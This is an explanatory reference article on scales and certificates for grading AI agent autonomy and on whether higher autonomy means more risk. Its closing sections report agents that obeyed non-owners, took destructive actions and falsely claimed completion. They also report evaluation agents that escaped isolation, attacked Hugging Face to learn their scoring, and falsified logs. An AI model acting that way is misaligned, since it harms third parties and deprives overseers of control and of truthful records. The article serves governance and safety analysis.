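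Some tests combine independence with success more directly. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a language model rate an agent's autonomy from 1 ("Did Not Complete") to 5 ("Autonomous Completion"). The scale sensibly doesn't penalize an agent for asking for information that only the user has. But an agent that works alone and fails gets a 1, so a reader can't tell from that score whether the agent needed constant help or got none.

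### What people do after the test

An agent that passes a test without help may still be closely supervised at work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. Of the 159 who used LLM tools, 74.8% said they substantially checked the tools' output before basing further tests on it. Respondents generally considered human involvement necessary, particularly to control risks and verify results, even if a tool could complete the technical work alone.

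People may also supervise less than the settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are only a formality, the agent's real level is higher than its configured one. Under SAE's rule, inattention wouldn't change the level, which is useful for deciding who is responsible. The real level is more useful for estimating risk, because an unread approval doesn't prevent mistakes.

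To support a claim that people really approve an agent's actions, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends giving reviewers proposals that contain serious errors, while the system blocks the proposed actions so that they do no harm. For an agent that hands work back to a person, the evidence includes how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and to take competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Neither code inspection nor assisted evaluation provides this information, because it depends on the people who use the agent.

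### Four agents side by side

The table shows grades for a ReAct agent that shops on the simulated WebShop site, Voyager in Minecraft, a coding agent such as Claude Code set to automatic approval, and the ten-day research agent of Nijkamp and colleagues. The grades are this reference's interpretation, not published ratings. The last column gives the nearest level on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

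| Agent | Human role | Task length | Persistence | Skill accumulation | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct on WebShop | Nobody takes part in the run | One purchase | None | None | 5 |
| Voyager | Nobody takes part in the run | Short tasks that build on each other over 160 rounds of prompting | The skill library lasts across tasks and into new game worlds | Writes, tests and stores its own programs | 5 |
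| Coding agent on automatic approval | The user sets the task, answers questions and can interrupt | Usually under a minute of run time per turn, occasionally over 45 minutes | Good within a session; between sessions it relies on saved files | Loads skills and can save new ones, usually at the user's request | Between 3 and 5 |
| Ten-day research agent | A person checks in daily and makes nine reserved decisions | Ten days and about 40 experiments | The work continued through 47 context resets | Adds rules to its workers' instructions during the project | 4 |

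The two oldest agents get the highest level. The ReAct agent failed more often than it succeeded, but its design puts it at level 5 because nobody helped it. In an assisted evaluation with a threshold of 80%, it would fail the first round. It might fail every other round too, since even human experts fell well short of 80%. The procedure has no level for an agent that fails even with its user in charge.

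Voyager's level 5 is also misleading because it doesn't reflect how much harm the agent's mistakes can do. Voyager runs without people, but only inside a game. If it digs in the wrong place, it loses some time and perhaps a tool. An agent that managed a company's bank account with equally little supervision would also be at level 5, and its mistakes could bankrupt the company. Feng and colleagues recognize this difference when they make an exception for closed environments.

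The coding agent is hard to place because its user has several roles. Automatic approval removes permission requests, which points toward level 5. But the agent still asks which approach the user prefers, as at level 3, and the user can stop it and edit the files, as at level 2. *MatOS* (2026) notes that Claude Code supports helper agents and workflows that users can save, so two people with the same product may be using different agents.

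Which of the two newer agents is more autonomous depends on what the evaluator counts. The coding agent is more autonomous in that it needs no approvals, while the research agent must leave certain decisions to a person. But the research agent works for about a day between visits, while the coding agent typically returns to its user in less than a minute.

Human intervention can still matter during long runs. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes agent-run projects that last from a few hours to days. In one, the agent designed a microwave device and accumulated 418 candidate designs over 140 hours of simulation. Users usually check on such projects occasionally to change the strategy or solve a technical problem, and the researchers found that this often adds substantial value compared with letting the agent continue alone.

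### Combining the ingredients into one grade

No agent in the table is ahead in every column. The research agent has the longest task, Voyager does the most to build its own skills, and the ReAct agent and Voyager have the least human involvement. Assigning a single grade requires either assuming that these properties rise together or weighting some more than others.

The six-level scale for robots in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is an example of the first choice. It combines the human role with the length of the task, the variety of the environment and, at the top, learning. At level 2, a robot performs one predefined task in a controlled setting while a person watches, ready to take over. At level 4, it completes long sequences of work with nobody on site, and people deal with exceptions later. At level 5, it works in unrestricted surroundings and keeps improving itself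 throughout its life.

A robot arm might sort the same three sizes of parcel behind a fence for a year with nobody watching. Its single task and controlled setting fit level 2, but the lack of human supervision fits level 4, so either level would mislead a buyer about the robot.

The single ladder makes it easier to describe a whole field. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports no evidence that any robot has sustained unattended operation at level 4 across a broad, validated range of work. People outside robotics can understand that claim, which would be much harder to state with four separate scores per robot.

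### ALFUS and its three axes

Engineers who worked on unmanned vehicles rejected the single grade long before LLM agents existed. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, summarize the results of 17 workshops, sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for people who build and use such vehicles. They point out that nobody considers a washing machine highly autonomous just because it needs no help during a wash cycle. They therefore describe a vehicle along three axes:

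- **Human independence** depends on how much of the mission time an operator spends interacting with the vehicle, how much of the plan a person makes in advance, and the operator's workload.
- **Mission complexity** depends on the number of subtasks, the coordination they require and how much the vehicle has to plan as it goes.
- **Environmental complexity** depends on conditions such as terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference.

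One proposed measure of environmental complexity is the number of moves a vehicle could make divided by the number that would be correct. In the middle of an open field, every move is correct and the ratio is 1. It rises as fewer moves are correct and is infinite when none are. The ratio can be the same for a wide bridge and one barely wider than the vehicle, so Huang and colleagues also consider how hard the correct move is to carry out.

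In ALFUS, "autonomy level" refers only to human independence, and the other two axes provide context. The reference scale runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, where human interaction approaches zero. Around level 4, the operator interacts with the vehicle 36–65% of the time, and around level 7 this falls to 6–35%.

The two newer agents are easy to place on this measure. If a person spends 20 minutes a day supervising the research agent, that is 1.4% of the time, which puts the agent close to level 10. If a programmer spends 30 seconds reading and replying after each 45-second turn, that is 40% of the session, which puts the programmer's agent at about level 4. The research agent is therefore much more independent of humans, even though it has to leave some decisions to a person.

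Huang and colleagues also considered averaging the three axes, but judged that a single index would probably be oversimplified. They give three combinations that each add up to 15:

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The vehicle in the second row does simple jobs almost alone. The one in the third row handles complicated missions, but only in easy surroundings. An army that needed a vehicle for complicated missions in rough country couldn't rely on either, although both have the same average as the vehicle in the first row. The lowest score would show that a vehicle has a weakness, but not which axis it is on. Huang and colleagues recommend the lower score in some cases, such as when a vehicle can plan complex maneuvers but can't perceive its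 surroundings well enough to carry them out.

Each axis score is itself an average of several measurements, and the averaging method was unfinished. In one example, a vehicle scores 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2. The calculation adds 6 and 9.6 and divides by two, which gives 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With the first method, two perfect scores of 10 would average 11 on a scale that ends at 10.

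Rating an agent with ALFUS takes much more information than assigning it a single level, and many of the ALFUS measures still had no defined scale in 2007. The axes also overlap. For example, heavy traffic makes both the environment and the mission more complex. ALFUS was designed for physical machines, and it wouldn't solve the problem with Voyager's grade. Minecraft has steep terrain, lava and monsters, so Voyager could get a respectable score for environmental complexity, but that score wouldn't measure how much damage a mistake could do.

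### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do include the damage an agent could do. They grade each agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is its capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is its power to affect its environment. Goal complexity rises from one simple goal to many subgoals that the agent must balance and order. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

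Efficacy combines the agent's impact with the type of environment. Impact can be constrained (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3). The environment can be simulated (1), mediated (2), where the agent affects the outside world only through people, or physical (3). For agents that do more than observe, the published matrix is equivalent to:

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A robot with intermediate impact in the physical world therefore has an efficacy of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. An agent that can only observe has an efficacy of 0.

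The table shows the four profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published. The row for Voyager is again this reference's own reading, based on their method.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
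| Voyager (own reading) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but AlphaGo can only affect a game. Voyager has the same limit, which its low efficacy reflects but its level 5 on the other scale did not. Its autonomy is 3 here because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, which is the reason AlphaGo received a 3.

The efficacy grade also has weaknesses. An agent with complete control of a simulation and a robot with a small effect on the physical world both get a 3, although only the robot could hurt someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as rough guides that need refinement. None of the three types of environment clearly fits an agent that deletes a company's database, which is a serious gap for coding agents. The database isn't a simulation, no person has to carry out the deletion, and the agent doesn't touch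 a physical object.

The autonomy dimension measures the range of tasks a system can do as well as the human role. At level 1 a system can do a single automated task, at level 2 it can do a range of them, and at level 3 it can do most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions. Lassiter and Bent therefore classify the scale as one based on the agent's task performance. The calculator agent does one kind of task, so it would probably be at level 1 even though nobody supervises it.

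Researchers have also interpreted the middle of the scale differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of commercial agents, treats level 3 as equivalent to level 2 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user and the agent plan together. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) implemented the same level as an agent that sends messages on its own and asks for approval only when it detects potentially sensitive information. The user's role is then much closer to that of an approver, at level 4. Even when a profile separates autonomy from other properties, people can still interpret the autonomy grade differently.

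### Ranking agents by their profiles

Profiles also make agents harder to rank. One agent clearly outranks another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Only three of the six pairs among the four published profiles have a clear order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outranks both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo's car outranks AlphaGo. The car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no clear order because the car has higher autonomy and efficacy but lower generality.

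Adding each agent's grades would give a complete ranking, with totals of 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for the car. These totals count a step in generality as equal to a step in efficacy, which nothing in the scales justifies. Someone deciding which agents need insurance might care mostly about efficacy, while an economist studying jobs might care more about generality.

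Neither these profiles nor ALFUS has a separate axis for persistence or accumulated skills. Goal complexity partly covers task length, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing an agent's tasks with human tasks by length. The ALFUS workshops discussed whether learning should be part of autonomy but postponed the decision. To show how the research agent differs from the coding agent, an evaluator would have to add persistence to whichever framework they used.

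It is also possible to keep a single level and report a few measurements with it. Besides their rate of mandatory interventions, Li and colleagues propose a loop-completion rate for chemistry agents:

R_d = (number of tasks in which the agent completes a loop of type d) ÷ (number of tasks attempted)

Suppose two agents at the same level each attempt 50 tasks that require them to revise a molecule after a computer simulation. One completes 45 tasks and the other 30, so their completion rates are 0.9 and 0.6. A laboratory can use the level to see what kind of work both agents do, and the rates to decide which one it can run unattended overnight.

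## Using levels to limit what agents may do

If a laboratory lets an agent run overnight because of its level, it is using a rating as a rule for what the agent may do. Someone then has to assign the level, make sure the agent stays within it, and decide what happens when the agent changes. A level can be a limit the agent may not exceed, or it can determine which controls an organization must put in place.

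### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data so that other developers and agents can read it.

A third party would issue the certificate. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company. The procedure has four steps:

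1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case".
2. The issuer runs its own private evaluations to check the case.
3. If the agent passes, the issuer grants a certificate for the level in the case.
4. If it fails, the developer can submit a new version of the agent, the case or both.

An autonomy case must show that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Suppose a travel agency wants a level 3 certificate for an agent that plans group tours. The objective might be that the agent always consults a planner before it commits to an itinerary. The argument could be that the harness blocks the booking tool until the planner has commented. The evidence would be the harness's code and records from several hundred test tours, and the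 scope would be this agency's booking system.

It is hard to prove that an agent operates no higher than a given level. Several hundred tests can show that the agent consulted the planner in those tests, but not that it always will. The case is much stronger if the harness enforces the consultation than if the agent has to recognize when to ask.

Users can also change an agent's level after the tests, for example by turning on automatic approval in Claude Code. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so evaluations before release can't fully measure it. An issuer would have to certify the agent at the highest level its settings allow, or require the developer to remove some settings.

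Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help developers decide what to test. Developers might focus on long-term planning in level 4 or 5 agents, and on how level 2 or 3 agents decide when to ask for feedback. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit. These benefits are predictions, since Feng and colleagues report no trial of certificates.

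### When an agent outgrows its certificate

A change to the agent's specifications or environment can void the certificate. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may change how it and its user divide the work. The developer then has to repeat the certification procedure, although the issuer could speed it up for a minor update.

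Feng and colleagues don't discuss agents that gain skills or memories after certification. By their criteria, a new skill probably counts as a change that requires a new certificate, because a program that Voyager stores works much like a new tool, and a written skill becomes part of the prompt when the agent loads it. An agent that saved a skill every day would then need a new certificate every day, which would be impractical.

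Memory can raise an agent's level even if its tools stay the same. The first veterinary clinic's agent stopped asking about rabbits once it had saved the receptionist's answer. If that agent were certified for level 3, where the agent consults its user, each saved answer would remove a reason to consult, and the agent could eventually exceed its certified level. The second clinic's agent wouldn't have this problem, because every booking still needs approval.

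An issuer could therefore certify limits that the harness enforces and let the agent learn freely within them. It could also require a person to review each new skill. Neither safeguard is secure if the agent can rewrite it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could edit the files containing their operating instructions. A certificate based on those instructions could be out of date after one conversation.

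### The Cloud Security Alliance's levels

In January, *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposed six autonomy levels, each with its own controls. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association for computer security, but the levels are not a CSA standard. He offered them for discussion and wasn't sure they were worth developing further.

| Level | What people do | Main controls | Who authorizes it |
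|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Perform every action, using the AI's information | Checks on output quality and information leaks | Not specified |
| 1: assisted | Approve each action | A gate that holds actions until approval | Business owner |
| 2: supervised | Approve a plan or batch of actions | Limits that keep the agent within the plan; ways to pause, cancel and undo | Manager and security team |
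| 3: conditional | Set boundaries and handle cases outside them | Boundaries that software enforces; escalation; logs | Formal review board |
| 4: high autonomy | Watch for anomalies and intervene | Continuous monitoring and a fast off-switch | Executives, who formally accept the risk |
| 5: full autonomy | Provide strategic oversight only | Adequate controls don't exist yet | Nobody; unsuitable for businesses today |

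Reviews would also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at level 1 to once a week at level 4. An organization that wants a more autonomous agent has to persuade more senior people and spend more on supervision, which gives it a reason to ask for no more autonomy than it needs. Reavis also suggests that an agent could drop from level 3 to level 1 automatically during a security incident.

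A rule based on levels has to specify which scale it uses. Suppose a company bans all agents above level 3. On Reavis's scale, it could still use an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000 and escalates larger ones. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it could not, because the agent's user only handles exceptions, which puts the agent at level 4.

Reavis argues that software has to enforce the boundaries. A policy that an agent may change only test systems means little if the agent also has access to the live ones. He leaves some questions open, including how an auditor would verify an agent's level.

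He also doesn't think the level alone is enough to determine the controls. A level 3 agent that makes easily reversible changes is much less dangerous than a level 3 agent that moves money. He suggests a matrix that matches controls to the level and the type of action. For financial transactions, it might require approval of each payment at level 1, limits on batches at level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at level 3.

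### "Levels of autonomy" in law and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but has no numbered scale. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this as requiring at least some independence from human involvement. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail to meet this requirement. A system that needs a person to enter every input still meets it if it generates the output itself, so even a level 1 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale would qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

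The Act treats learning separately, as an optional property. An AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness", which means its behavior can change through learning while it is in use.

The level of autonomy matters more for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight of these systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The law firm Arthur Cox, writing about the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that human oversight is a duty for systems already in that category. The level of autonomy therefore doesn't decide the classification, and adding an approver would probably not take a system out of the category.

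The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act does not treat AI agents as a separate category. The additional duties for high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027, for some and on August 2, 2028, for others. Autonomy can also be decisive when officials judge whether the general-purpose model underlying an agent poses "systemic risk", and providers of such models must consider autonomous capabilities in their risk management. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

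Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as guidance for organizations and emphasizes that humans remain accountable. IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework, advises organizations to assess an agent's risks by its level of autonomy, the scope of its actions and whether people can reverse them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar approach by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which classifies agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

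The report for the Australian government by Reid and colleagues bases its tiers on who governs the interacting agents, not on autonomy. One organization may control all of them, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. If a company connects its purchasing agent to unknown sellers' agents, the purchasing agent's autonomy level might not change, but the company can no longer correct or shut down every agent involved. A rule based only on autonomy level would not account for this loss of control.

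### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

AI developers also use the word "autonomy" in their safety policies, but mostly to describe what a model can do. Feng and colleagues examined Anthropic's October 2024 policy and Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, which both used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as AI research, as a risk threshold. Developers still track this ability. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, Google considers how far AI research has become automated.

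A threshold of this kind concerns the model's capability, so it applies even if every customer supervises the model closely. Feng and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail result can be misleading. Suppose a level 5 agent passes a test of whether it can earn money without help, while a level 4 agent fails because it has to wait for approval. If a single "yes" would let the level 4 agent succeed, the two are about equally risky, but the test makes the level 4 agent look safer.

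This objection is strongest if the user is careless or wants to cause harm, because such a user will approve the agent's request. A careful user might refuse, in which case the approval step does reduce the risk. An assisted evaluation would at least show how little help the agent needed to pass.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents at the highest level of autonomy because the risks to people grow as people give up control. They warn that a fully autonomous agent would leave people no control they could use to prevent harm.

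An ordinary mistake can do serious damage if nobody can stop or correct it, so the argument doesn't depend on a malicious agent or a bad model.

Feng and colleagues make two exceptions for level 5 agents, which can serve as arguments against banning all such agents. One exception is for agents in a sealed environment. Voyager is a persuasive example, because banning it would protect no one.

The other exception is work too complex for people to follow, where a person's corrections could make the result worse. This exception is convincing if something other than a person can check the result, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof too long for anyone to read. But if an agent writes a 30-year economic plan that neither people nor software can check, the user's confusion is a reason to trust the plan less. Even where people shouldn't interfere with the details, they could keep the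 power to change the goal, which level 5 takes away.

### Does a higher level mean more risk?

Anthropic's study of agent use is a partial test of the claim that risk scales with autonomy, since it scored the two separately. These are some of the groups of actions with the highest average scores for risk or autonomy:

| Kind of action | Autonomy (1–10) | Risk (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
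| Installing fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Hiding malicious features in software, probably as a security test | 8.0 | 6.0 |

These groups show that a more autonomous agent isn't always riskier, but Anthropic selected them from the extremes, so they can't establish how closely risk and autonomy are related overall. In the full data, most actions had low risk scores while autonomy varied widely, and few groups of actions scored high on both. Anthropic expects high scores on both to become more common as agents spread beyond software.

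These scores don't refute Mitchell and colleagues, however. Anthropic's risk score reflects how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong. Supervision mainly affects a different part of the risk, the chance that someone catches a mistake in time:

expected damage = number of errors × share that nobody catches × damage per uncaught error

Suppose one agent sends meeting reminders and another pays suppliers, and each makes 100 errors a month. A careful approver would catch 80 of each agent's errors.

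| Job | Damage per uncaught error | With the approver | With nobody checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting reminders | $5 | $100 a month | $500 a month |
| Supplier payments | $2,000 | $40,000 a month | $200,000 a month |

Removing the approver makes either job five times as costly, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim for one agent doing one job. But the supervised payment agent is still 80 times as costly as the unsupervised reminder agent. A company that reserved its strictest controls for its most autonomous agents would apply them to the reminder agent instead of the payment agent.

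Even for a single job, how much risk a higher autonomy level adds depends on the person approving the agent's actions. Someone who approves everything without reading it catches no errors, so removing that person would raise the level without raising the risk.

### Wide permissions at a low level

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had low autonomy on one scale but could still do a lot of damage. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents lasting memory, email accounts and a chat service. The agents could run any command on their own isolated virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail.

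The researchers describe 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and used up computing resources. Several said they had finished a task when they hadn't. In one case, an agent disabled its own email program to keep a secret, without making sure the secret was gone. The agents also resisted some attacks. For example, one refused to help send emails under a false identity.

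Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, place these agents at only level 2 of Mirsky's scale. The agents could do tasks such as sending email by themselves, but they couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners, as level 3 requires. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently.

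In this case, the low level is a sign of risk, because the agents were at level 2 for lack of an ability that would have made their wide permissions safer. A rule that imposed strict controls only from level 3 upward would have left them with almost no controls. On Reavis's scale, the same agents might be close to level 4 because they had so few restrictions, and executives would have had to accept the risk.

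The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were trying to cause them. They also didn't test the same agents with narrower permissions, which would have shown how much of the damage was due to the permissions.

### When isolation fails

An incident in July 2026 weakens the argument that a controlled environment makes full autonomy acceptable. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most seem to have been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, often because their tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete.

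These agents worked without a user, which corresponds to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Their level stayed the same while the number of systems they could affect grew enormously. A certificate would no longer have covered them once they left the approved environment, but it couldn't have stopped them from leaving or alerted anyone that they had.

They also worked together, and METR concluded that as a group they reached goals that probably none of them could have reached alone. A certificate based on tests of a single agent wouldn't reveal this. Reid and colleagues make the similar point that failures in multi-agent systems can come from interactions between agents rather than from any one agent.

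A level 5 user's logs and off-switch are not much use if nobody notices the problem, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The logs weren't fully reliable either, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined, although all those it found were small falsifications.

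The agents never alerted a human and considered doing so in only three to six cases, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose staff worked on the investigation. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. A reporting channel might have helped the second group, but the agents made no effort to find one.

The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail, but weaker evidence about autonomy levels. The main model involved was internal, and METR had no group of supervised agents for comparison. METR also had to rely on AI agents to analyze most of the records, and found that those agents made mistakes.
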